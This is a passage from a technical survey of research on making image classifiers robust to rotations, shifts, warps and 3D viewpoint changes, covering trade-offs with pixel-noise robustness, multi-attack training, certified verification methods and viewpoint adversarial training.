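The last term shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of positions, N, grows. For N = 49 and the values above, Tramèr and Boneh estimate numerically that the average error is at least about 42.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The proof relies on the strong feature being hard to recognize once it has moved. If its average were ±10 instead of ±1, a classifier could take the value farthest from zero among the 49 positions. Weak features almost never go beyond ±5, so this classifier would find the strong feature wherever it was moved, even with noise of 0.28, and would make almost no errors under either attack. The theorem would still hold, but its bound would be informative only for an enormous number of positions.

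Real features seem closer to the recognizable kind. A car's wheel covers many pixels in a distinctive arrangement, and a convolutional network scans the whole picture for that arrangement. A wheel shifted by 3 pixels is therefore easier to find than a single number among 48 similar ones. Rotation changes the arrangement, though, so some of the problem remains.

### Random rotations over the full circle

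In *Can we have it all?* (2021), Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues studied random rather than worst-case rotations, of up to 180 degrees. They trained networks on progressively larger rotations and measured how often noise changed the networks' predictions. They also trained networks on progressively stronger noise and measured how often a random rotation changed the predictions.

Improving robustness to rotations weakened robustness to pixel noise, and vice versa. This trade-off appeared on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 by 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes. It appeared both in ordinary networks and in networks equivariant to quarter turns, so building in some rotational symmetry did not remove it. Training on larger rotations also reduced the average distance from an image to the nearest point where the prediction changes, which is consistent with the loss of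 robustness to noise.

The table shows the effect on CIFAR-10 accuracy. The network is VGG-16, the noise limit is 8/255, and each test picture gets one random rotation of up to 180 degrees either way.

| Training | Natural | Noise | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.89% | 0.05% | 33.99% |
| Rotations | 85.00% | 0.00% | 83.78% |
| Noise | 80.08% | 44.88% | 33.07% |
| Noise on rotated pictures | 54.60% | 32.79% | 53.69% |
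| Rotations, then noise on rotated pictures | 60.27% | 35.94% | 59.02% |
| Curriculum | 64.96% | 36.01% | 61.41% |
| Rotations, then curriculum | 66.58% | 37.16% | 63.04% |

The standard network already fails on nearly every image at this noise limit, so rotation training cannot make it much less robust to noise. The loss of robustness that Kamath and colleagues report shows up only under weaker noise, such as 2/255. Noise training lowered accuracy on rotated pictures by less than a point, although it lowered natural accuracy by almost 13 points. Neither single-attack network gives strong evidence here of a conflict between the two kinds of robustness.

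The conflict appears when one network trains on both noise and rotations. That network classifies rotated pictures almost as accurately as upright ones (53.69% against 54.60%), and the ratio, about 98%, is the same as the rotation specialist's. Under noise, it keeps 60% of its natural accuracy, compared with 56% for the noise specialist. So rotation and noise reduce its accuracy by about the same share as they do for the specialists, but it is much worse at recognizing pictures overall. This looks more like a task that is too hard for the network than like two kinds of robustness cancelling each other.

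### The statistical model

Kamath and colleagues support their experiments with a second Gaussian model, which differs from Tramèr and Boneh's in which features the rotation moves. The central feature x₀ equals the label y with probability p and stays in place. Each weak feature xₜ has mean 2cₜy/√d, where the cₜ form a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s. A rotation moves the weak features around a circle, so the pattern no longer lines up with what the classifier learned. The best classifier for unrotated inputs has an accuracy of at least 97% on them, but 85% or less after a rotation.

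According to the theorem, a classifier with accuracy 1 − η under noise has accuracy of at most ηp/(1 − p) on rotated pictures. Conversely, a classifier with accuracy 1 − η on rotated pictures has accuracy of at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − η)/p under noise. For example, if p = 0.6, a classifier that is right on 97% of rotated pictures is right on at most 35% of pictures with noise.

This conflict is weaker than it first appears. A classifier that uses only the central feature has accuracy p under noise and under every rotation. When p = 0.95, it does very well against both, which the theorem allows. When p = 0.6, it does badly, but so does every other classifier under noise, because the attacker can reverse all the weak features, leaving only the central one to rely on. The same calculation applies to upright pictures, where 97% natural accuracy also implies at most 35% accuracy under noise. The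 model therefore seems to describe a conflict between accuracy and robustness to noise that depends little on rotation.

Robustness to noise helps against rotation in this model. A rotation changes each weak feature's mean by either zero or 4/√d, and the noise limit is 4/√d, so the noise attacker can imitate any rotation. A classifier is therefore at least as accurate on rotated pictures as it is under noise. The preprint version of *Can we have it all?* uses this to prove a lower bound on accuracy under rotation. It also considers a limit in which p approaches 1/2 while accuracy under noise approaches 100%. No classifier can reach that limit, because accuracy under noise can't exceed p.

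In photographs, noise of 8/255 can't reproduce a large rotation, so this benefit should appear only for very small movements. Zhang and Wang found roughly this for warps of 0.3 pixels.

### How far a curriculum helps

Training on one kind of attack after the other doesn't make a network robust to both, because the second round undoes much or all of the robustness gained in the first. When Kamath and colleagues took a network trained on noise and continued training it on rotations alone, its accuracy under noise fell to zero. When they reversed the order, accuracy on rotated pictures fell back to 33%.

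Their alternative is a curriculum, CuSP, which makes both attacks stronger in stages. It rotates each picture at random, searches for adversarial noise on the rotated picture and trains on the result. The maximum rotation rises from 120 degrees to 150 and then 180, while the noise limit rises from 2/255 to 4/255 and then 8/255. Both limits rise when the learning rate drops, first at epoch 75 of 100, so most of the training uses the mildest attacks.

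The curriculum raised natural accuracy by 10 points, accuracy on rotated pictures by 8 and accuracy under noise by 3, compared with training on full-strength noise and rotations from the start. Most of the gain seems to come from gradually increasing the noise. Increasing only the noise, with rotations at full range throughout, gave 62.17% natural accuracy and 61.07% on rotated pictures. Increasing only the rotations, with noise at full strength throughout, gave 58.08% and 55.54%.

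The best version of the curriculum starts from a network trained on rotations. It is still almost 8 points less accurate under noise than a network trained only on noise, and 21 points less accurate on rotated pictures than one trained only on rotations. A simpler recipe, which starts from the same network and then trains on both noise and rotations at full strength, achieves much of the improvement. Compared with that recipe, the curriculum raises natural accuracy by 6 points, accuracy on rotated pictures by 4 and accuracy under noise by 1.

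### Local warps and global rotations

In *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, Sun, Li and Lin (2021) trained networks on pixel noise from searches with different numbers of steps. They then attacked the same networks with both flow fields, which warp the image, and affine transformations, which include rotation, shift, shear and scaling. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, a set of larger photographs, stronger noise training steadily raised accuracy under warps, but accuracy under affine transformations tended to fall.

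Sun and colleagues explain this by which pixels the networks rely on. They computed saliency maps, which mark how strongly each pixel influences the correct class's score. In networks trained on noise or warps, the influential pixels were few and clustered around object outlines, while training on affine transformations spread influence smoothly over many more pixels. A warp attack mostly distorts edges, so a network that relies on an object's overall outline instead of fine texture may withstand both warps and noise. The maps are consistent with this explanation, but they can't show that the difference in influential pixels causes the difference in robustness.

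The result for warps agrees with earlier stAdv tests, which found partial protection. The result for rotations is less certain, because Sun and colleagues used gradients to search for damaging affine transformations. On CIFAR-10, their standard network scored 57.3% under this search and their noise-trained network scored 18.9%, averaged over several strengths. Noise training had also looked harmful under a gradient search in Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, but their grid search did not confirm this. In Sun and colleagues' tests too, noise training may only have made the loss surface easier to search with gradients.

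The limit on the affine attack is also hard to interpret. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues let each entry of the transformation matrix change by up to 1.0, which is enough to collapse the whole picture to a single point. The attack's strength therefore depended on the number and size of the steps, and it does not convert easily into degrees of rotation.

Their own combined spatial attack adds a flow field to an affine transformation and searches for both at once. They report a much smoother loss surface than for rotations and shifts alone, which supports Engstrom and colleagues' suggestion that extra parameters make the search easier. Training on this attack did not reliably protect against rotation. It raised the affine score from 16.7% to 78.8% on MNIST but lowered it from 57.3% to 41.0% on CIFAR-10. Perhaps the flow field was the easiest way to fool the network, so the search barely used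 the affine part and the network got little training on rotations.

### Adjusting the weights during training

Training against several attacks at once requires deciding how much weight to give each. Training on the worst attack lets the strongest one dominate. Sun and colleagues found that as they strengthened the noise, this method produced nearly the same network as training on noise alone. Averaging over the attacks with equal weights has the same problem to a lesser degree.

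Their method, Pareto adversarial training, recalculates the weights for every batch. Let L₀ be the ordinary loss and L₁, L₂ and L₃ the losses under noise, warps and affine transformations. The weights α₀ to α₃ minimize

Σᵢ Σⱼ E[ (αᵢLᵢ − αⱼLⱼ)² ]

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, and the three attack terms α₁L₁, α₂L₂ and α₃L₃ must add up to a chosen number r on average. The formula pushes the weighted losses towards equality. If the noise loss is 2 and the affine loss is 0.5, the affine loss needs four times the weight to make them equal. A larger r shifts weight from ordinary pictures to attacked ones. The name comes from Pareto optimality, a state in which no goal can improve without another getting worse.

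With moderate noise in training, the method barely improved on equal weights. On CIFAR-10, it raised the scores by 2.0 points under noise, 0.5 under warps and 1.4 under affine transformations. The difference was much larger with stronger noise in training.

| Training with stronger noise | Natural | Noise | Warps | Affine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 56.39% | 64.11% | 82.45% | 51.36% |
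| Adjusted weights, r = 3.7 | 79.69% | 58.70% | 77.62% | 67.56% |

The adjusted weights lost about 5 points under noise and under warps, but gained 16 under affine transformations and 23 on ordinary pictures. This is a good trade-off for most purposes. Sun and colleagues claim that the method balances the goals perfectly, but they compare it only with equal weights and worst-attack training, not with a smaller fixed weight for the noise chosen by hand. Their method also still needs someone to choose r.

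### A law or a limit of these networks

People can recognize objects in photographs that are slightly tilted or faintly noisy, so a classifier robust to both exists, at least for moderate rotations. No theorem about simplified features can rule it out. The open question is whether networks can learn such a classifier from the available data.

On MNIST, rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 removes most noise of up to 0.3, because most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. A network trained on rotated and shifted digits after this rounding should keep most of its spatial robustness and gain robustness to noise. Tramèr and Boneh mention that rounding works well against this noise, but they did not test it with spatial training. An attack that combines rotation and noise would be harder to stop, because interpolation turns the edges of a rotated digit grey, and noise can change whether a grey pixel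 rounds to 0 or 1.

Tramèr and Boneh point out a similar shortcut for CIFAR-10. Rotated and shifted pictures have black borders, so a program could send pictures with borders to the spatial specialist and all others to the noise specialist. This would reach the best possible average of 76.8%, while their network trained on the average loss reached 73.0%. The shortcut would be useless for photographs from a tilted camera, which have no black borders, but it shows that the gap in this experiment comes from training rather than from a conflict in the task.

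The amount of data probably matters too. Tramèr and Boneh report that their CIFAR-10 networks trained on both attacks reached 100% accuracy on the training images, apparently under attack as well. The networks had enough capacity to fit noise and movement together, but they could not carry this over to new images. The natural remedy is more training images. Raghunathan and colleagues had recovered over half of the natural accuracy lost to noise training by adding unlabelled images, but none of these experiments varied the number of images when training on noise and rotations together.

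Kamath and colleagues' VGG-16 had a different problem, a drop in natural accuracy to 54.6%. Their task was harder than Tramèr and Boneh's, with rotations over the full circle and noise twice as strong. The curriculum recovered part of the lost accuracy with the same network and images, so at least that part of the loss came from the training procedure. A larger network might recover more.

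## Training for provable robustness to geometric transformations, from 2019

The search in adversarial training gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certification computes an upper bound that holds for every transformation in the set, including those the search didn't try. If this bound is low enough, the classifier provably labels the image correctly under all of them. Certified accuracy is the share of test images with such a proof. The true worst-case accuracy lies between certified accuracy and grid accuracy.

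The upper bound depends on the network's weights, so training can lower it by gradient descent. But if the bound is far above the true worst loss, training mostly penalizes the network for the imprecision of the calculation. Researchers have therefore worked on making the bounds tight and fast enough to compute at every training step.

### Bounding one pixel of a rotated picture

The simplest method tracks a lowest and a highest possible value for every number in the calculation.

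1. Split the range of angles into small pieces, such as 0 to 2 degrees.
2. For each pixel of the rotated image, find where its source point can lie as the angle varies within the piece.
3. Work out the lowest and highest value the pixel can take.
4. Pass these intervals through the network, layer by layer, to get an interval for each class score.
5. Accept the piece if the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

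The image counts as certified only if every piece passes.

Take a pixel 10 columns to the right of the centre. As the picture turns from 0 to 2 degrees, the pixel's source point moves up to 0.35 pixels vertically. (It also moves 0.006 pixels horizontally, which this example ignores.) Suppose the source point starts on a pixel with value 0.8 and moves towards a neighbour with value 0.6. After it has moved by t, bilinear interpolation gives

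(1 − t) · 0.8 + t · 0.6

The true value therefore stays between 0.73 and 0.80. Interval arithmetic bounds the two weights separately, the first between 0.65 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.35. This gives a lower bound of 0.65 · 0.8 = 0.52 and an upper bound of 0.8 + 0.35 · 0.6 = 1.01. The resulting range is seven times as wide as the true one, because the calculation allows the weights to be both low or both high, although they always add up to 1.

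Smaller ranges of angles give tighter bounds. For 0 to 0.25 degrees, the interval runs from about 0.76 to 0.83. For 0 to 6 degrees, each weight can be anything from 0 to 1, so the bounds don't restrict the pixel at all.

The intervals then widen further as they pass through the network. Suppose two pixels always have the same value, somewhere between 0.5 and 0.6, and a layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is 0, but interval arithmetic gives −0.1 to 0.1 because it treats the two pixels as independent. Each layer can add errors of this kind.

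### DeepG: lines instead of constants

In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), Balunović, Baader and colleagues presented DeepG, a system that preserves the relationship between pixel values and the angle by bounding each pixel between two linear functions of the angle. The bounds passed into the network therefore retain information about how pixels change together, such as one darkening while another brightens.

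In the paper's example, a handwritten digit rotates by an angle φ of 0 to 45 degrees, and DeepG finds a lower bound on the value of one pixel. It computes the pixel's value at five random angles, for example 0.98 at 0.1 radians and 0.44 at 0.7 radians, then finds the line that stays at or below all five values with the smallest average gap, 1.07 − 0.9φ. Between the sampled angles, the pixel's true value may fall below this line. DeepG therefore splits the range into ever smaller parts and uses a proven limit on the slope to bound the largest violation, here 0.08. Lowering the line by this amount and a tolerance of 0.02 gives 0.97 − 0.9φ, which is below the pixel's value at every angle.

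DeepG's bounds are proven because it derives its slope limit from the formula for the rotated pixel, whereas GeoRobust, the search tool by Wang and colleagues, derives its limit from samples.

The table gives the share of correctly classified images that each method certified. The last column gives the share that stayed correctly classified under an attack with 100 random transformations. The tests used 100 images per dataset and left out those that the network misclassified without any transformation.

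| Transformations | Intervals | DeepG | Survived attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 7.1% | 87.8% | 100% |
| MNIST, shifts up to 2 pixels | 0.0% | 77.0% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 28.4% | 87.8% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 2° and shear up to 2% | 0.0% | 54.2% | 94.4% |

For CIFAR-10 rotations, all but one of the images are either proven robust or successfully attacked. For rotation with shear, 40% of the images are neither, so the network's true robustness could be anywhere in that 40-point range.

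Balunović and colleagues also compared training methods, using MNIST shifts of up to 2 pixels. Random augmentation cut the success rate of the random attack from 52% to 4%, but DeepG could certify only 46.5% of the images. Adding adversarial training against pixel noise raised the certified share to 77.0%, while noise training alone gave 20.2%. Adding noise training probably makes robustness to shifts easier to prove because the bounds include many images that no shift produces, and these resemble shifted images with added noise.

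### Putting the bound into the training loss

DeepG took many seconds per image, far too long for training. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) returned to intervals and sped up their computation. The source points and interpolation weights depend on the angle and image size but not on the pixel values, so the verifier computes them once for a whole batch. It stores only the nonzero weights, typically less than 1% of the total. A graphics processor can then handle every pixel in the batch at once.

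They report that the verifier is 60 to 42,600 times faster per image than DeepG. The largest speedup is for MNIST rotations, where the time fell from 19 seconds to 0.00045 seconds. On CIFAR-10, the verifier is 60 to 168 times faster. Each verifier ran on networks trained in a way that suits it, so these figures reflect differences between the networks as well as between the verifiers.

Their method, certified geometric training, minimizes

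κ · ℓ( f(T(x; θ)), y ) + (1 − κ) · ℓ( f̂(T(x; [θ − ν, θ + ν])), y )

Here ℓ is the classification loss, θ is a random transformation and f gives the class scores. The second term uses the worst possible scores, f̂, over a small interval around θ. If the correct class scores between 2 and 3 and its rival between 0 and 1.5, the loss uses 2 and 1.5. Training starts with κ = 1 and ν = 0, which is random augmentation, then gradually lowers κ to 0.5 and widens the interval.

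Each training step bounds the loss over only a small part of the range. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees in either direction, the training interval is at most 0.001 degrees wide, so the full range contains at least 20,000 intervals. Training passes through the data 120 times, so it covers at most 120 intervals per image. The method is closer to augmentation with a safety margin than to minimizing the worst loss over the whole range. After training, the verifier proves robustness by checking every piece of the range.

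The next table compares these networks with the earlier ones, which were trained on augmented images with pixel noise and certified with DeepG. Each cell gives natural accuracy, then certified accuracy, which is now a share of all test images. DeepG's certified figures come from 100 images, and the others come from 10,000.

| Transformations | Earlier networks, DeepG | Certified geometric training |
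|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 99.1% / 86.0% | 99.1% / 94.2% |
| MNIST, shifts up to 2 pixels | 99.1% / 77.0% | 99.2% / 89.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 71.2% / 65.0% | 80.5% / 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 2° and shear up to 2% | 68.5% / 39.0% | 70.1% / 51.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, rotation up to 5°, seven-layer network | – | 26.0% / 13.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, rotation up to 5°, wide residual network | – | 32.2% / 17.4% |

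Only the first row matches a range that Engstrom and colleagues covered in their grid search. Under the worst rotation of up to 30 degrees, their standard MNIST network had at most 71.0% accuracy, while the certified network had at least 94.2%. The gap is large, although the networks differ in design.

Certified training gives somewhat lower natural accuracy than augmentation alone, which reached 83.7% on the CIFAR-10 rotation task. Each pass through the data took only 18% longer but needed three times the memory. The interval verifier could certify just 0.04% of images for the network trained with augmentation alone, mostly because intervals are loose on networks that weren't trained with them. That network may well be far more robust than this.

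Widening the training interval raises certified accuracy but lowers natural accuracy. For scaling by up to 2% on Tiny ImageNet, going from the smallest to the largest setting changed certified accuracy from 9.4% to 16.5% and natural accuracy from 28.5% to 25.2%.

### Steering angles

Yang, Laurel and colleagues also trained a network that predicts a steering angle from a road photograph of 66 by 200 pixels. The output is a number rather than a class, so the verifier bounds the predicted angle over all rotations of up to 2 degrees.

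| Training | Average error | Certified average error | Average width of the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 6.07° | 97.56° | 180° |
| Augmentation with dropout | 4.85° | 96.65° | 178° |
| Certified geometric training | 5.36° | 8.05° | 5.43° |

Without certified training, the bounds are useless because they allow nearly any steering angle. Certified training narrows them to about 5 degrees and also reduces the ordinary error from 6.07° to 5.36°. Yang, Laurel and colleagues suggest that the interval term prevents overfitting. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced the ordinary error even more, so only the tight bounds require certified training.

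### Better verifiers change the picture

Recent work has focused mainly on verifiers. No new certified training method for geometric transformations seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, but a faster verifier has made the older results look different.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, rebuilt DeepG as Super-DeepG, which runs on graphics processors and is eventually meant for aircraft runway detection. Super-DeepG replaces the linear program with a direct formula. The best line must touch at least one sampled value, so the method finds the best line through each sample and keeps the best of these. It also replaces the repeated splitting with one fine, fixed mesh. On MNIST, Super-DeepG took 0.40 seconds per image instead of 211.

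This speed allows smaller pieces. For the MNIST network from 2019, certified accuracy under rotations of up to 30 degrees was 86% with 6-degree pieces and 98% with 1-degree pieces. Natural accuracy on the same 100 images was also 98%, so the network was provably robust on every image it classified correctly, and the 12-point shortfall with 6-degree pieces had come from loose bounds. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) had instead tightened the bounds by using several line segments per pixel. It reached 91% with 6-degree pieces but took 28 seconds per image.

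These results weaken the case for certified training. Yang, Laurel and colleagues had concluded that training networks for certification and using a fast, loose verifier is more effective than using tight bounds on other networks. On CIFAR-10 rotations, both approaches certify 65% of the 100 images that DeepG used. Certified training still gives higher natural accuracy there, 80.5% against 71.2%.

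On Tiny ImageNet, a network with no special geometric training did better than the seven-layer network with certified training. Cohen and colleagues tested the first network on 100 images, where its natural accuracy was 59%. Super-DeepG certified 18% of the images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, 36% for scaling of up to 2% and 48% for shear of up to 2%. The seven-layer network had reached 13.1%, 15.2% and 18.7%. With 100 images, the standard error is 4 to 5 points, so the difference for rotation may be chance, but the other two are too large for that. The networks may also differ in ways other than geometric training. Even so, certified training seems to have lowered the seven-layer network's natural accuracy so much that it had few correct answers to certify.

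Tight bounds are still necessary for networks without certified training. On the CIFAR-10 network from 2019, the interval verifier certified 23% of images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, compared with 65% for Cohen and colleagues' method. Dividing the rotation range into pieces of 0.000002 degrees instead of 0.00002 didn't help. It should have helped in exact arithmetic, so rounding may be responsible, since a rotation of 0.000002 degrees moves even the corner of the image by less than a millionth of a pixel.

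### Smooth warps

*Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (2020) certifies an image against every flow field that moves pixels by at most δ. The method computes the range of values each pixel could take and passes these ranges to the network verifier. When the image is greyscale and its pixels can all move independently, the ranges describe the possible images exactly.

Real warps are usually smooth, so the method can also require that the displacements of neighbouring pixels differ by at most γ. Separate ranges for each pixel's value are then too loose. For example, if brightness rises by 0.1 per column and pixels move by up to 0.3 columns, each value changes by up to 0.03. Separate ranges allow one pixel to gain 0.03 while its neighbour loses 0.03, but if γ is 0.1 columns, the two changes can differ by at most 0.01. The method adds such limits as linear constraints, which exclude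 many images that no smooth warp can produce.

### Voting over random angles

A different kind of proof avoids tracking bounds through the network. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, classify an image by a vote over many randomly rotated copies. This resembles the voting that Engstrom and colleagues used at test time, but with angles from a bell curve of standard deviation σ, which makes a guarantee possible. If the winning class gets a share of at least p_A and every other class at most p_B, the vote has the same winner for all further rotations of up to

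r = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. With σ = 10 degrees, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, r is 12.8 degrees. The method works because rotating the picture by γ only shifts the bell curve of angles by γ, and a small shift changes the probabilities only slightly, whatever the network does.

This argument requires that turning a picture by γ and then by β gives the same result as turning it once by β + γ. Interpolation breaks this rule. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 0 becomes 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 after a shift of half a pixel, and 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 after a second half-pixel shift. A single one-pixel shift gives 0, 0, 1, 0. Rotations blur pictures in the same way, so the copies of a turned picture differ from the copies of the original.

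Fischer and colleagues fix the argument by adding a second vote. They first bound the interpolation error, which is the L2 distance between the picture rotated twice and the picture rotated once. Then they add random pixel noise to each copy and take the second vote. Earlier work had proved that such a noise vote can't change within a certain L2 distance. If that distance is larger than the interpolation error, both pictures get the same label, and the argument for angles holds again.

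They bound the error in several ways. One bound is computed from sampled training images and holds for a new picture with a stated probability. Another is computed separately for each test image, which makes it tighter but requires the unrotated original. The most demanding method starts from the rotated picture alone, computes limits on every original that could have produced it, and bounds the error over all of them. A deployed classifier needs this last kind of guarantee because it never sees the original. DeepG and similar methods don't provide it, since they prove robustness around a known original, and rotating a picture back doesn't restore that original.

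*TSS* (2020) also smooths over the transformation's parameters where transformations combine exactly. For rotations, it avoids turning a picture twice by rotating the original directly to each of many closely spaced angles. It then uses noise votes to certify a small L2 ball around each result and checks that the balls also cover the angles in between. According to *GSmooth* (2022), both approaches work only for simple transformations that are easy to analyse. It extends smoothing to more complex ones. *DeformRS* (Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) extends smoothing to flow fields.

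Smoothing gives a weaker guarantee than interval or linear bounds. The vote shares are estimated from samples, so a certificate has a small chance of being wrong. The guarantee also applies to the vote rather than to the network itself. Yang, Laurel and colleagues point out that each classification can take up to 10,000 runs of the network. But smoothing treats the network as a black box and works on networks of almost any size. Fischer and colleagues certified rotations of up to 30 degrees for 50% of the images they tested from Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

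### The largest networks and ranges

Deterministic proofs have covered much smaller networks. In 2019, Balunović and colleagues certified a CIFAR-10 network against rotations of up to 2 degrees. The network had 312,000 neurons and 83.8% accuracy. The proof succeeded for 91.1% of correctly classified images and took almost nine minutes per image. It succeeded for 82.2% on an 18-layer network with 558,000 neurons, but training that network for certification had left it with only 40.2% natural accuracy.

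None of these deterministic proofs covers the usual combination of 30-degree rotations and 3-pixel shifts. With the piece sizes that Yang, Laurel and colleagues used on MNIST, rotation alone takes 240 pieces per image, and adding horizontal and vertical shifts would take about 3.5 million.

Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, tested much larger ImageNet classifiers, including a 152-layer network and vision transformers. Their method follows a single curve that fills the transformation set, so it searches over one parameter instead of several. It estimates how fast the network's output can change along the curve, so its results are provably correct only under certain conditions. Zhang and colleagues found no incorrect results on a large set of benchmarks, but Cohen and colleagues excluded the method from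 their comparison because it lacks an unconditional guarantee.

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) extends DeepG's approach to homographies, the distortions that a flat surface undergoes when a camera moves. Finding the source point under a homography requires a division. If the denominator can reach zero within a piece, the pixel value may jump and no finite slope limit exists, so the method needs an extended formula for the bounds.

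## From flat images to viewpoints, 3D shapes and large pretrained models, 2018 to 2026

Software can use a homography to compute how a flat surface would look from another angle, starting from the original picture alone, but this doesn't work for a solid object that turns. If a photograph shows only the front of a bus and the bus turns by 40 degrees, its side comes into view, and moving the photograph's pixels can't produce that side. Training on the worst viewpoint therefore requires a way to draw the object from any direction, such as a 3D model. The search for that viewpoint covers positions of the camera or the object instead of warps of one photograph.

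### Familiar objects in strange poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, bought 3D models of 30 objects, each from a different ImageNet class. Twenty were vehicles and ten were other street objects, such as traffic lights. The ImageNet classifier Inception-v3 had an accuracy of 83.2% on ordinary views of the objects, with 36 views per object. On random poses, each defined by three angles and three coordinates, its median accuracy across objects was 3.09%.

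The second figure exaggerates the effect of turning an object. The random poses covered every angle and a wide range of distances, and most correct predictions came from objects close to the camera. Many errors may therefore come from objects that looked very small. Alcorn and colleagues also consider classifying an object in an arbitrary pose to be an ill-posed task.

Their tests of small changes are more informative. They started from random poses that the network classified correctly and changed one parameter at a time. The smallest change that caused an error was typically 8 to 10 degrees for the angles and 2 pixels for a horizontal shift. Even smaller changes may be enough, because they tried only 100 random values per parameter, which are 3.6 degrees apart on average over a full circle. But many starting poses were probably unusual, and the network may have only narrowly classified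 them correctly.

Alcorn and colleagues also searched for poses that produce a chosen wrong label. They estimated the gradient by rendering the object at a slightly higher and a slightly lower value of each of the nine numbers that encode a pose, so each gradient step took 18 renders. The gradient search succeeded in 92% of attempts and random search in 78%, whereas for flat rotations ten random draws beat 200 gradient steps. These results may not conflict, because both pose searches started from a promising pose that random sampling had found. The gradient search also used 18 times as many renders if random search drew one pose per step.

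Training on bad poses worked only for the objects used in training. It cut the error rate of AlexNet, an older classifier, from 99.67% to 6.7% on random poses of the 30 training objects. On seven other objects, the error rate fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. A network trained on a single fire truck can memorize that truck without learning what fire trucks have in common.

### Searching over many viewpoints at once

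Ruan, Dong and colleagues described a method called VIAT in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023). They used 1,000 synthetic objects from 100 ImageNet classes, with nine objects per class for training and one for testing.

VIAT draws each object with a neural radiance field (NeRF), a small network trained on pictures of the object from many sides. For any point and viewing direction, the NeRF gives a colour and a density. To draw a pixel, the software follows a ray from the camera and adds up the colours along it, giving denser points more weight and the points behind them less. For example, if the first point absorbs 60% of the light and the second absorbs half of the rest, their colours get weights of 0.6 and 0.2.

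The training objective is

min over w of Σᵢ max over pᵢ of ( E [ L(w, Rᵢ(v), yᵢ) ] + λ · H(pᵢ) )

Rᵢ(v) is the picture of object i from viewpoint v, and v again has six parameters. The inner search is over whole distributions of viewpoints, pᵢ, and E is the average over viewpoints drawn from pᵢ. H is the entropy of pᵢ, which is higher when pᵢ is more spread out.

The search uses a distribution of viewpoints because the loss has several separate peaks as the camera moves, much as it does for flat rotations. A search for one viewpoint ends on one peak, and a network trained on that viewpoint may still fail at the others. An earlier attack, ViewFool, fits a single bell curve and has the same weakness. VIAT fits a mixture of 15 bell curves, which can cover different peaks. Each round of its search runs as follows.

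1. Draw 100 viewpoints from the mixture and render the object from each.
2. Compute the classifier's loss on each picture.
3. Adjust the centres, widths and weights of the bell curves to make viewpoints with a high loss more likely.
4. Adjust them again to raise the entropy, so that the mixture doesn't shrink onto a few viewpoints.

The search uses only loss values, because computing gradients through the renderer would take too much memory. Averaging over a range of viewpoints also smooths the loss, which should make the search less likely to get stuck on narrow, low peaks. The search may still miss the highest peak, but training no longer depends on finding it.

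Spreading out the attack's distribution lowers its success rate only slightly. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, a mixture of five bell curves succeeded 91.6% of the time, compared with 92.1% for one bell curve and 64.1% for random search. The entropy rose from −10.17 with one curve to −0.69 with five. If Ruan and colleagues used natural logarithms, this is like making the distribution about five times as wide in each of the six parameters.

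Ten rounds of search take 1,000 renders per object, or 900,000 for all the training objects. VIAT therefore does a full search only at the start, then updates one random object per class in each pass through the data, which takes 100,000 renders. Over 60 passes, each object gets six or seven updates.

Ruan and colleagues found that the viewpoints that fool the classifier are very similar for different sofas, so half of the time VIAT may borrow the viewpoint distribution of another object in the same class. The added variety matters because the distributions get worse during training, and the classifier can then overfit to a limited range of viewpoints, according to *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023).

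The table shows accuracy on ImageNet photographs and on new objects seen from bad viewpoints that the mixture search found. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a newer kind of network than ResNet-50.

| Training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, bad viewpoints | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, bad viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 85.60% | 8.98% | 92.88% | 29.10% |
| With renders from common viewpoints | 85.76% | 19.30% | 92.78% | 46.48% |
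| With renders from random viewpoints | 85.82% | 33.52% | 92.78% | 67.34% |
| VIAT, one bell curve | 85.66% | 58.75% | 92.70% | 82.03% |
| VIAT, mixture | 85.70% | 59.61% | 92.56% | 83.13% |

Searching for bad viewpoints adds 26 points over random viewpoints for ResNet-50, with almost no loss on photographs. Using a mixture instead of a single bell curve adds much less, about one point here and 3 to 5 points when ViewFool is the attack. With only 100 test objects, a single object can account for a one-point difference.

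These accuracies are averages over viewpoints drawn from an adversarial distribution. An attacker who picked the worst viewpoint of each object would lower accuracy further, so the figures aren't comparable with grid accuracy.

The gains on independent pictures were also much smaller. On frames from real videos of five kinds of object, VIAT raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.5 to 5.5 points. On ObjectNet, a set of pictures with unusual viewpoints and poses, accuracy rose from 35.9% to 37.4%. Either robustness to rendered objects carries over only partly to these pictures, or the pictures contain few of the viewpoints that VIAT trains on.

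### Rotations that need no interpolation

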